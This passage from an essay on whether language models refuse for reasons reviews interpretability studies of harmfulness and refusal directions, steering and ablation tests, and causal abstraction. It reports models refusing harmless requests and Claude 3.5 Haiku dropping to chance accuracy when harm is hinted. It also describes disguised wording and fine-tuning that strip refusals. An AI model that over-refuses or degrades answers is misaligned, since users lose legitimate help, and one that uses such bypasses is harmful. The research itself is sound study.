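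Pushing along the harmfulness direction made the model more likely to refuse when it had to respond to a request, and more likely to answer "Certainly" when it had to say whether the request was dangerous. Both effects make sense if the direction represents harmfulness. If it only promoted words of refusal, it should have made "No" more likely in the second case. The refusal direction, by contrast, makes negative replies more likely whether or not they fit the question.

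The harmfulness direction therefore comes fairly close to meeting Millière and Buckner's three conditions for representation. It carries information about harmfulness, affects behaviour in a way suited to the task, and can misrepresent, since some persuasively worded harmful requests score as harmless. If the nurse's message produces such a state, which then leads to the refusal, H is a carried consideration and not just a name for the switch.

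Harmfulness may not be a single consideration, however. The researchers computed separate harmfulness directions for different categories of risk. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. This fits the circuit in Claude, where many particular harms lead to a more general response. It also fits the nurse's case, because "someone might take an overdose" is a more natural reason for refusing her than "this is harmful".

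The researchers suggest that steering along the harmfulness direction sometimes fails to produce a refusal because the harm signal isn't always enough by itself. The signal could be acting as a consideration that others can outweigh, but the same failures could also occur if the direction was measured imperfectly. They describe their results as an existence proof and caution that larger models may differ.

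### Many kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that aren't dangerous. A user might ask a text-only model to transcribe a recording, leave out information the model would need, or ask why it did something it couldn't have done, such as hitting him. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Each direction came from 32 requests that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones.

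In Gemma, different samples of the same kind of refusal gave almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of about 0.95 or more. Directions for different kinds typically had similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes were close (0.92). The direction for incomplete requests was almost at right angles to the one from a dataset designed to detect mistaken refusals (−0.06). Earlier work had also revised the single-direction finding. According to Joad and colleagues, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that several independent directions can mediate refusal, and in 2026 Zhang and Sun separated a direction for detecting harm from one for carrying out the refusal.

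But when Joad and colleagues steered the models along their 11 directions, all had very similar effects on whether the models refused. They used 200 test prompts, half of them harmful, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. Under strong steering along any direction, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. The clearest exception was in Qwen, where steering along the direction for incomplete requests left both rates at about 50%. Joad and colleagues compare the directions to a single control knob and conclude that the choice of direction mainly affects *how* a model refuses.

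Part of this similarity comes from steering so hard that the model refuses nearly everything. At a lower strength, all the directions still made Gemma refuse harmless prompts, but the refusal rate ranged from 47% to 100% depending on the direction.

The wording of the refusals differed much more. Another language model sorted the steered replies by the grounds they gave. In Gemma, the directions for humanizing requests (such as the question about hitting someone) and for unsupported ones always led the model to say it was unable to do what the user asked. Several of the safety directions always led it to call the request harmful, illegal or unethical. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the humanizing direction replied that it was an AI and wasn't capable of stealing. This ground fits the direction the researchers chose, but it is a poor one for refusing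 the request, since the user hadn't asked the model to steal. The effect was weaker in Llama, where the humanizing direction most often led to replies about safety.

Each direction may represent a different consideration, such as "this is dangerous" or "I can't do this", any of which can lead to a refusal. Alternatively, each may represent a plan for what kind of apology to write. Joad and colleagues can't easily tell these interpretations apart because they read the activations just before the reply begins. They note that earlier positions might help to distinguish features that respond to the request from those that shape the output. An experiment like the one with "Certainly" and "No" could also help. If steering along the direction for unsupported requests also changed the model's answer to a separate question about what it can do, the direction would probably represent something about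 the model's abilities.

They also looked for sparse-autoencoder features that the different kinds of refusal share. At each of three layers in Gemma, they listed, for each kind of refusal, the 1,000 features that best distinguished refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones. Almost 900 of the layer's 16,384 features were in all 11 lists. Since the lists are long, many of these features may distinguish refusals only weakly, but the overlap helps explain why steering along different directions has similar effects.

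It is unclear what the shared features represent. GPT-4 labelled each feature from the prompts that activated it most. One feature got a label about commissioning harmful public messages when the prompts came from all the datasets, but a label about unsupported formats when they came only from requests beyond the model's abilities. The feature may respond to something both sets of prompts share, such as being requests the model should decline, in which case it is closer to a trigger for refusing than to a consideration in favour of it. Or the labels may reflect the choice of prompts more than the feature itself.

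Another of their results suggests that even the switch isn't simple. They compared refused with answered requests in Gemma, separately among harmful and harmless requests. If the activations just before the reply contained one general refusal signal, the two comparisons should have given nearly the same direction, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.28. The direction for refusing harmless requests was also nearly perpendicular (cosine similarity 0.10) to the usual "refusal direction", which contrasts refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones. This is further evidence that the usual direction mixes harmfulness with refusal, and mistaken refusals may involve a partly different mechanism.

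### An act without its reason

Suppose a researcher steers a model along the refusal direction while it reads a request for a cake recipe. The model refuses, but if it represents harmfulness and refusal separately, it would still classify the request as harmless. On the causal account, H isn't the reason for this refusal, because nothing that carries H caused it. The refusal resembles what Clarke's Diana does after the chip in her brain takes over. The model might add that baking the cake could hurt somebody, but this would only make the refusal appear to have a reason.

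Now suppose the researcher steers along the harmfulness direction instead, and the model refuses the same request. This refusal does have a cause that carries H, even though the request about cakes is still harmless. As with Othello, the mistake doesn't prevent H from being the model's reason. The state's origin in the researcher's intervention doesn't matter much either, since a person who is tricked into a belief and acts on it still acts for a reason. But the state must lead to the refusal in the right way, and strong steering might bypass the ordinary route. We would need separate evidence to show whether models use that route when nobody intervenes.

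The refusals to explain how to "strangle" options or "sever" employment involved no intervention. If the harm score was low in these cases, as it was for most refused harmless requests, H probably wasn't the reason for them either. The violent words may have been enough to trigger the refusals. The same model could therefore give the nurse and the trader identically worded refusals, the first because of the danger and the second because of a verb. Whether models refuse for reasons need not have one answer for every refusal. But a low score at the end of the message doesn't prove that the model never represented harm, since it might have done so at a later token or in a form that the average misses.

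These findings support the permissive view more than the demanding one. They identify states that probably carry H and lead to refusals, but none that represents harm as counting against answering. A model could say that a request could cause harm without representing that harm as counting against answering, just as a poisoner could say that a poison is harmful without treating that as a reason not to use it.

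Another experiment in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* produced a case similar to the poisoner. The researchers trained models on between 50 and 400 examples of accepting harmful requests. The models began to accept other harmful requests, but their harm scores hardly changed. The training seems to have weakened the connection between representing harm and refusing, while leaving the representation largely intact. If a model has an aversion to harm that plays the part of a desire, it is more likely to lie in that connection than in the state that represents harm, because the training apparently removed the aversion but left that state in place.

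### Where opposing influences act

An influence that makes a refusal less likely could weaken either the harm signal or only its effect on the output. In the second case, the model would still carry H while doing what H counts against, so H would be a better candidate for an outweighed reason. Both seem to happen. The same researchers examined ways of getting models to answer harmful requests. Persuasive wording sometimes moved the harm score to the harmless side, while other methods suppressed the refusal signal but often left the harm score high.

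Yeo and colleagues compared plainly worded harmful requests, which the models refused, with versions whose wording disguised the harmful purpose. The table shows how much less active the features were on the disguised versions.

| Model | Reply to the disguised request | Fall in refusal features | Fall in harm features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | answered | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma | refused | 18% | 30% |
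| Llama | answered | 40% | 10% |
| Llama | refused | 10% | 5% |

In Llama, the disguise mostly affected the refusal features, as if it had blocked the effect of the harm signal. In Gemma, it also weakened the harm features considerably. Influences that oppose refusal may therefore act in different places even in models of similar design. The earlier doubt about whether the harm features represent harm applies here too.

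In an example from Gemma, once added words had strongly reduced the refusal features, reversing the harm features reduced the refusal features only a little more. This doesn't establish that the added words gate the harm features' effect. Under simple summing, the harm features should have kept their full effect, but a feature's strength can't fall below zero, and the refusal features were already so low that there was little left to remove.

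Some causes that compete with harm aren't reasons to reply. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was partway through explaining how to make a bomb, its features for bomb-making were about 80% as strong as when it refused the same question asked directly, yet the probability that it would begin to refuse at that point was only about 5%. Lindsey and colleagues describe a competition between refusing and completing the explanation, and find that grammar and consistency with the earlier text largely determined what the model wrote until the sentence or clause ended. The grammar of an unfinished sentence is not a reason to give out dangerous information. An outweighed signal is therefore evidence of competing causes, but it doesn't show that each cause represents something that could count for or against the reply.

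Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, measured such a competition more directly. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions. When they added a statement to each question suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. A base model, which had not gone through the later training, still got every question right. Goel and colleagues call these results preliminary.

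The model usually still represented which answer was correct. Features that mark an answer as correct were less active overall, but in 93% of cases they were more active on the correct answer than on the wrong one. The interference came later, in the *attention heads* that normally pick out the answer. An attention head lets the computation at one token use information from earlier tokens. It scores each earlier token by how the features at the two tokens combine, and takes the most information from the tokens with the highest scores.

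Normally, features for needing an answer combine with features for a correct answer to raise the right answer's score. With the harmful statement added, this still happened, but a second combination lowered the scores. It involved features for detecting harm and a "refuse-and-redirect" feature, which in other conversations is active when the assistant notices harm in a request and offers an alternative. An invented formula shows roughly how this could work. Let $R$ be the strength of the refuse-and-redirect feature, and let $h_c$ and $h_w$ be the strengths of harm detection on the correct and wrong answers:

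$$S_c = 4 - 1.5\,R\,h_c, \qquad S_w = 1 - 1.5\,R\,h_w$$

The head favours whichever answer has the higher score. Suppose $R = 1$, $h_c = 3$ and $h_w = 1$ with the harmful statement. The last column gives the accuracy Goel and colleagues measured.

| Condition | $S_c$ | $S_w$ | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful statement ($R = 0$) | 4 | 1 | 100% |
| Harmful statement | −0.5 | −0.5 | 48.1% |
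| Harmful statement, $R$ lowered to 0 | 4 | 1 | 93% |
| Harmful statement, $h_w$ raised to 3 | −0.5 | −3.5 | 81% |
| Harmful statement, $h_c$ lowered to 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 | no consistent recovery |

The formula fits every row except the last, where it wrongly predicts that the model will recover. Goel and colleagues suggest that harm detection may be spread over many features and layers, so weakening one feature on the correct answer isn't enough for the model to recover.

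The formula adds the harm term to the term for the correct answer, so the two compete, but the harm term doesn't switch the other off. The formula also multiplies harm detection by $R$, which resembles gating, because harm has no effect on this route unless the refuse-and-redirect feature is active.

The fourth row bears on the demanding view. When Goel and colleagues strengthened harm detection on the *wrong* answer, the model mostly went back to the correct one. The same kind of feature made the model less likely to choose whichever answer it was active on. This is a small step towards representing harm as counting against an option, beyond just making refusals more likely whenever harm is mentioned. But the feature responds to harmful phrases, and the experiment doesn't show that it tracks what would happen if the user received the answer. The model also chose the wrong option only about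 half the time, whereas an agent that wanted to keep the answer from a dangerous user would choose it nearly every time.

The opposing features also don't closely resemble the nurse's legitimate purpose (L). They represent which answer is correct and that the user needs one, but L is about *why* she needs it.

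## Whether a model uses a feature or only reacts when it is changed

Suppose again that Ruth knew about her worn brakes but refused only because of the late return. The brakes were then a reason she had but didn't act on. A friend who wonders whether they affected her decision might tell her that they are about to fail completely. Ruth would then refuse anybody. This shows that worry about the brakes can make her refuse, but not that it made her refuse her colleague.

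Steering experiments have a similar limit. If a model refuses when a researcher strongly steers a feature, this shows that the feature can affect refusals. The model may still refuse ordinary requests because of something else.

### Four claims about a feature

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) distinguishes four claims that researchers often conflate. A feature is *associated* with a concept if its value differs depending on whether the concept applies. It *controls* a behaviour if editing it changes the behaviour. It is *sufficient* to the extent that its values on ordinary inputs are enough to reproduce the behaviour. The model *uses* it to the extent that the model's own computation depends on those values.

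Their main example is abstention. In 2025 Ferrando and colleagues described two sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. One activates more strongly on the names of films, cities, songs and basketball players that the model knows about, and the other on names it doesn't know. Che and Li confirmed this association on 800 held-out names. They also confirmed that steering with the unknown-name feature increases abstention, which rose from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown names.

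But the steering raised the feature to about 118, while its median on unedited questions was 4.8 and its maximum 31.7. So Che and Li took 400 new questions and set the feature to chosen values at only the last token of the name. A value of 15.5, higher than about 95% of its ordinary values, raised abstentions from 37% to 38.5%. The 95% interval for this 1.5-percentage-point change runs from −1.2 to 4.2, so there may have been no effect. A value of about 118 raised abstentions by 12 points. This 12-point rise is the fair comparison for the 1.5-point change, because the rise from 33% to 79% came from other questions and from an edit that covered more tokens.

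All of these questions were about names the model didn't know, so the feature might already have been doing what it normally does. A better test starts with a name the model knows.

### Installation, removal and rescue

Che and Li pair each question about a known name with a similar question about an unknown one. The unedited model abstains on a share $A_k$ of the known-name questions and a share $A_u$ of the unknown-name questions, so the ordinary difference in abstention is $A_u - A_k$.

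*Installation* copies the feature's value from the unknown name into the question about the known one, which changes the first share to $A_k'$. *Removal* copies the value for the known name into the question about the unknown one, which changes the second share to $A_u'$. Each gives a fraction of the ordinary difference:

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{A_k' - A_k}{A_u - A_k}, \qquad \rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{A_u - A_u'}{A_u - A_k}$$

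If installation is 1, the feature's ordinary value is enough to produce the whole difference. If removal is 1, the whole difference disappears without that value.

In *downstream rescue*, the researchers first edit an earlier layer so that both the feature and the behaviour change. They then leave that edit in place, restore the feature to its ordinary value, and measure how much of the original behaviour returns. If the earlier layer affects abstention through the feature, most of the original behaviour should return. Removal and rescue test whether the model uses the feature, while installation tests whether the feature is sufficient to produce the behaviour.

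The raw counts for Llama 3.1 8B show how this works. Che and Li found a direction there by subtracting the average activations for known names from those for unknown ones, and tested it on 400 pairs. The unedited model abstained on 120 questions about known names and 299 about unknown ones. Installing the direction's value raised the 120 to 280, so

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{280 - 120}{299 - 120} = \frac{160}{179} \approx 0.89$$

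Removal lowered the 299 only to 287, which gives $12/179 \approx 0.07$.

| What Che and Li edited | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-name feature, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Verb-agreement features, Pythia | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

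The two published features transfer little of the difference, and none of their four effects is clearly distinguishable from zero. But the intervals are wide because there are only 148 pairs, and the interval for installing the unknown-name feature reaches 0.34.

In Llama, the direction's ordinary value is nearly enough to make the model abstain, but the model abstains almost as often without it. In Gemma, abstention depends a good deal on the direction, but installing it isn't enough to make the model abstain. If each direction carries its model's ignorance, Llama's resembles a reason that would have been enough for Ruth to refuse but that her refusal didn't need, while Gemma's resembles a reason her refusal needed but that wouldn't have been enough by itself.

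The last row shows that a set of features can score highly on every test. The 147 features in this set help Pythia-70M, a very small model, choose between verbs such as "is" and "are". These scores still depend on how researchers write the values into the model. A second method matched the requested feature values far more closely, but installation fell to 0.80 and rescue to 0.56. Later layers take the activations as input, not the feature values that an autoencoder computes from them, so two edits can give a feature the same value but affect the model differently.

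Che and Li also checked whether edits within the natural range can change a refusal at all. They computed a refusal direction from prompts that differed only in whether they told the model to answer or to refuse. Setting it to its average value on the refusal prompts raised refusals by 29 points on 100 new prompts (interval 18 to 39). So the published features' small effects aren't due to a test too weak to detect anything. But the direction was computed from prompts that told the model to refuse, so it may have nothing to do with danger.

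*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) comes closer to the nurse's case. While Gemma 2 9B read harmless questions, researchers set 250 features associated with refusing harmful requests to their average values on harmful requests. The model refused 8 of 50 questions, once calling language learning "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". Random features of matched size produced no refusals in 150 attempts. The effect is real but modest, and setting 250 features to their averages at once may create a combination that no actual request produces.

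It is also unclear how far results about abstention apply to refusals of dangerous requests. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) estimated separate directions for the two kinds of refusal. A model could use its danger features while making little use of its unknown-name feature, or the reverse.

### Why removal can understate a cause

If a researcher removes the state that carries the possible harm (H) and the model still refuses the nurse, this doesn't show that H wasn't the reason. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), researchers deleted attention layers while a language model was recalling facts and found that other parts of the network compensated. They ask whether the output should be attributed to the layer that has the effect in the intact network or to the circuits that compensate once that layer is gone. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language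 Models* (2024) reports such compensation in many later layers of several models, though it is imperfect and varies a lot between components.

Capraru's shopper had a backup reason of this kind, since she would have gone shopping for yogurt even if avocados had not been discounted. Likewise, if a researcher removed H, the model might still refuse in reaction to the drug name, even though H had caused the original refusal.

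*Overdetermination* is slightly different because both causes are active from the start. Suppose Ruth has the late return and the brakes equally in mind, and either would be enough to make her refuse. She would still refuse if only one were removed, so a test that removes one reason at a time would imply that neither caused her refusal. The researcher can instead remove both together. If the refusal survives each single removal but not the joint one, at least one of the two was a cause. To find out whether the second feature was active all along or only became active when H was removed, the researcher can weaken H gradually and measure the second feature's contribution. A backup should stay inactive until H falls below some level, while an independent cause should contribute the same amount throughout.

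Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, did something like this with four chat models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the strength of this main signal and measured the contribution $E_r$ of many later components. It was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

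Here $\lambda$ is 1 when the main signal is at its ordinary strength, 0 when it is gone, and −1 when it has the value for the opposite verdict. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well. Of 81 later components, 52 were *counterweights*, with a negative $\gamma_r$. In the intact model, they opposed the main signal in proportion to its strength. Ahmad and colleagues argue that what looks like a backup switching on is usually a counterweight ceasing to oppose the main signal.

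Suppose (with invented numbers) that the main signal adds 10 to the score for refusing and a counterweight subtracts 2, so the total is 8. If a researcher deletes the main signal, the counterweight disappears too, and the score falls by 8. She would underestimate the signal's contribution by 2, even though no backup had compensated for the deletion. The counterweight opposes refusing, but its strength comes from H and not from anything that favours answering the nurse, so it is more like the drag on a moving car than like a con-reason such as Ruth's concern about the hospital visit.

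The effect of removing a feature also depends on where in the model researchers remove it. Removing Che and Li's refusal direction at one layer and token lowered refusals by 6 points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. The information that the model should refuse may have been available in several places, so removing it from one had little effect.

### Why a successful edit can mislead

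An edit can also produce an effect through a part of the network that is ordinarily idle. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network that has three hidden units. With suitable weights, on an input $x$ it computes

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output $y$. The unit $h_1$ tracks the input but has no connection to the output, while $h_2$ has a connection but is always 0. If we run the network on $x = 0$ and copy in the component along the combined direction $h_1 + h_2$ from a run on $x = 1$, where the sum is 1, the edit divides that sum equally and sets both units to 0.5. The output becomes $2 \times 0.5 + 0 = 1$, exactly what the network gives for $x = 1$. The edit produced this output through $h_2$, a *dormant pathway* that the network never uses, even though the result looks like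 a perfect installation.

This can happen even when the copied value is natural. In the example, the copied sum of 1 occurs on a real input, but $h_2 = 0.5$ never does. Che and Li acknowledge that their edits may also leave the model in an overall state that no input would produce. They edit the stream that connects the layers, where this illusion is thought to be less likely than inside a layer. A simple check is to copy only the part of the direction that connects to the output. In the example, that part is $h_2$, which is 0 in both runs, so copying it has no effect.

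Some researchers dispute that such cases are illusions. One of their arguments, as Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) report in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, is that the explanation still lets people predict and manipulate the model. That may be all an engineer needs, but Davidson asked what moved the agent to act, and someone can manipulate Ruth through her brakes without learning that.

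Researchers can also create a misleading effect by searching for a large one. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) examines methods that train a direction so that copying it from one run to another changes the answer. When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film review, copying one such direction changed the output three times as much as copying the whole final state, which contains that direction. Since the effects of the parts roughly add up to the effect of the whole, the rest of the state must have had an opposing effect about twice as large as the whole state's. Changing only the direction's training objective removed most of the excess. The effect of copying the whole state is therefore a useful reference, and a part with a larger effect isn't better evidence of a cause.

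Che and Li made this kind of comparison using different names for the same thing. For example, Gemma answers questions about the game Battlefield Play4Free more accurately when they use that name than when they use "BFP4F". On 500 such pairs, the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole state at the name recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the known-name feature lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The advantage therefore comes from something in that state other than the feature labeled as representing known names.

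A third problem affects experiments that remove a component by setting it to zero. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B to choose the capital of a country from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same on every question. The model needed these neurons to answer, but there was no evidence that they carried information about the particular country. A feature that is active in every conversation could likewise be necessary for refusing the nurse without representing any danger. Che and Li's removal test avoids this problem by replacing a component's value with the value from a similar input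 instead of zero.

### Matching a model to an algorithm

If the model refuses for a reason, the danger and the nurse's purpose should both affect the reply, in different ways. *Causal abstraction* tests this kind of structure as a whole. The researcher proposes a simple algorithm and a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. In the nurse's case, the variables could be whether the request is dangerous, whether it has a legitimate purpose, and whether the model refuses.

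Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use this idea to say what it is for a network to implement an algorithm. The central condition is

$$\tau(\mathsf{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathsf{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ the algorithm, $\tau$ the mapping, $i$ an edit to the network and $\omega(i)$ the corresponding edit to the algorithm. Editing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding edit to the algorithm. Suppose the algorithm refuses dangerous requests that have no legitimate purpose. If a researcher changes only the part of the network that maps to "dangerous", the network should start to answer whenever the algorithm would.

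Whether a network matches an algorithm depends heavily on the choice of mapping between them. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, both matching or both differing. No groups of neurons corresponded to the steps of the natural algorithm, but researchers found the steps after rotating the space of activations. Rotation seems harmless, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. They also matched untrained language models, with random weights, perfectly to an algorithm for a language task. An untrained model doesn't refuse requests because they are dangerous, so a perfect match isn't enough to show that a trained model does.

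Restricting the mapping to simple operations such as rotation avoids this result, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how simple the mapping must be. Geiger and colleagues think generalization and prediction are the best place to look for an answer. A researcher who fitted a mapping on requests about drugs could check whether it predicts the effects of edits on requests about explosives. A mapping that only encodes the answers for the requests it was fitted to would probably fail this test.

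Causal abstraction also raises a problem about mistakes. If the model that refused to explain how to "strangle" options did so because it misread the request as dangerous, the algorithm "refuse if dangerous" fails to predict the refusal, while "refuse if dangerous or if there is a violent verb" predicts it. A researcher who always prefers the better fit will never find that the model mistook something for a danger, because she will build the mistake into the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues notice this and suggest that a less accurate algorithm can be the better explanation, for example because it is simpler.

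### Is the reason indeterminate or only unknown?

Even without complicated mappings, several explanations can fit one behaviour. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and searched it almost exhaustively. They found 85 *circuits*, parts of the network that performed the task perfectly on their own. Each circuit had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as logical steps. When they instead started from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect ways to map one or the other onto the network.

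Larger models have the same problem. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". They found two circuits, one with 1,158 connections and one with 1,289, that shared only 96. Each circuit chose the right name every time with the rest of the network switched off. But when they deleted only the smaller circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing would give, although 1,193 of the larger circuit's connections were still there. So a circuit that can do the task in isolation doesn't necessarily do it independently in the intact model.

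Refusals may be similar. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang and Miehling (2026) also found several distinct directions that control refusals of unsafe requests about equally well.

Whether this makes the reason for a refusal indeterminate depends on how the explanations differ. If two circuits both lead from a state that carries H to the apology, a researcher might be unable to say which connections mattered, but the reason would be H either way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a harmless difference. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five models for a simple copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but connections found with one kind of word also worked for the other, and the researchers could swap internal states between rare and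 common words without disturbing the result.

Other explanations differ over the consideration itself, such as whether the model refused the nurse because of the danger or because of the drug name. If some further request or edit would distinguish the two explanations, the reason is only unknown. It would be indeterminate if both explanations predicted the same result for every possible request and edit. The tiny network comes closest to this because it has only four basic inputs, which leaves no new ones to test. A language model accepts an enormous variety of requests, and Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when one network had to learn several tasks at once. The reasons for most refusals therefore seem better described as unknown than as indeterminate.

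If training never required the model to separate danger from drug names, and a single feature responds to both, then editing that feature would change both at once. A causalist should then say that the model refused because of a mixture that has no ordinary name, and that there is no fact about which of the two it acted on. This wouldn't refute causalism. Davidson's challenge is to explain what makes it true that someone acted on one reason and not another, and in some cases there may be no such truth to explain.

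### What would justify saying "because it was dangerous"

Suppose a researcher has found a candidate feature and wants to explain why the model refused the nurse. To isolate the danger, she could compare the nurse's message with one about dummy tablets that carry the painkiller's name but contain no drug. If the model refuses the nurse's message but answers the other, she can copy the feature's value from each run into the other, and each result would support a different claim.

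| What she has shown | What she can write |
|---|---|
| The feature is stronger on dangerous requests | "This feature tracks danger" |
| Pushing the feature hard produces refusals | "This feature can make the model refuse" |
| The nurse's value, copied into the dummy-tablet question, produces a refusal | "The feature's ordinary value is enough for a refusal here" |
| The dummy-tablet value, copied into the nurse's question, produces an answer | "This refusal depended on the feature" |

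To write that the model refused because the request was *dangerous*, she also needs evidence that the feature represents danger and not just something such as the tone of a medical question. The experiment that made models answer "Certainly" or "No" was designed to provide this kind of evidence. She should check that the effect doesn't exceed that of copying the whole state and doesn't run through a dormant pathway. She should also remove the main alternative causes, such as a reaction to the drug name, both on their own and together with the danger feature. If the refusal disappears only when both are removed, at that point she can write only that the danger or the drug name caused it.

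These results have to concern the particular refusal in question, because averages can hide differences between cases. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual methods average over many examples and return one circuit, without checking whether the model handles all the examples in the same way. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task, but that only a small part of each example's circuit recurs across examples. In Che and Li's data, removing the direction from Gemma made it answer only 28 of the 86 questions about unknown names on which it had abstained, although the removal score of 0.61 suggests that the direction explained most abstentions. The abstention can fairly be said to have depended on the direction in those 28 cases. This removal gives no evidence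 of such dependence in the other 58, though a backup may have hidden it.

None of the studies above applies all of these tests to a refusal of a dangerous request. Even if a refusal passed them all, the state would also have to cause it in the right way. Harm features helped to cause Claude 3.5 Haiku's wrong answers to two-choice questions, but the model did not withhold the right answers on purpose, just as Davidson's climber did not deliberately let go of the rope. If installing the danger feature produces a coherent refusal and leaves the model's answers to unrelated questions intact, the effect looks more like a decision. If it also makes the model bad at arithmetic, the feature is probably disrupting the computation, and the refusal may be just one result of that disruption.

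## Whether refusals change when the reasons change

If a model refuses the nurse because of the possible harm (H), it should answer when there is no such harm, for example when she asks about dummy tablets. It should also answer when her legitimate purpose (L) is strong enough, as when a patient has already swallowed a whole packet. Researchers can test this by sending the model many requests that differ in H or L. They don't need to look at activations, so they can study large commercial models whose internals only the developers can see.

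### Recognising a reason and reacting to it

Reasons-responsiveness is the disposition to act differently when the reasons for and against acting are different. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, Fischer and Ravizza (2012) use it to explain when people are morally responsible for what they do. On their account, people are responsible for an action only if the mechanism behind it, roughly the process that actually led to it, is their own and responds to reasons.

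They divide responding to a reason into recognising it and reacting to it. Suppose Ruth's colleague tells her that his mother may not survive the weekend. If Ruth sees that this is a strong reason to lend him the car and does so, she both recognises the reason and reacts to it. If she tells him she knows this may be his last chance to see his mother but doesn't lend him the car, she recognises the reason without reacting to it.

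A mechanism is *strongly* responsive if the agent would recognise and act on any sufficient reason to do something else. Fischer and Ravizza think responsibility can't require this much, since it would excuse everyone who knowingly does wrong. A mechanism is *weakly* responsive if the agent would act on such a reason in at least one possible situation. This requires too little, because Ruth would pass even if she lent her car only to people who needed it on a Tuesday and refused everyone else, however desperate. Under their own standard, *moderate* responsiveness, the agent must recognise reasons in a pattern that makes sense, but she only has to react to one of them in some possible situation.

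A model might refuse for a reason without being responsible for anything, so it doesn't have to meet this standard. But the distinction between recognising a reason and reacting to it is useful for describing what models do.

The restriction to the actual mechanism also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on compatibilism describes a case in which Frank Zappa is playing the banjo and would pick up his guitar if Jimi Hendrix asked him to. A demon who wants to hear the banjo would make Zappa carry on, but never has to step in. With the demon there, Zappa would play the banjo whatever Hendrix asked. He is still playing for his own reasons, so we should ignore the demon when we ask what would have changed his mind. A developer might similarly install a separate filter that replaces any dangerous answer with an apology. If the model itself refuses the nurse, the filter played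 no part in the refusal.

One model can also contain several mechanisms, so its replies to options traders who ask about a "strangle" may be weak evidence of why it refused the nurse.

Causalists treat a refusal's responsiveness to reasons as evidence of what caused it. If the model would have answered a safe version of the question, something connected with the danger probably caused it to refuse the dangerous one. This evidence can mislead when a backup reason would have caused the refusal anyway, or when many small reactions to words happen to track danger. For Sehon and Dennett, the pattern of what the model would do is what makes the explanation true, not evidence of some further fact about its reasons.

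Insensitivity is harder to interpret. Suppose Ruth has resolved never again to lend her car to anyone who returned it late. She would refuse however ill the mother was, and the late return would still be her reason. She would be treating it too rigidly, but her refusals would depend on it, because she would lend the car to someone who had always returned it on time.

### Refusing to help people break bad rules

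*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested how models respond when users want to get round a rule that doesn't deserve compliance. In some cases the rule-maker has no authority, as when a military junta imposes a curfew. In others the rule is unjust or absurd, or somebody applies a sensible rule unfairly, for example to things people did before it existed. There are also cases where the rule is sound but the user has a compelling reason to be an exception. The control cases are requests to evade rules that do deserve compliance. The authorities range from national governments to landlords and sports clubs.

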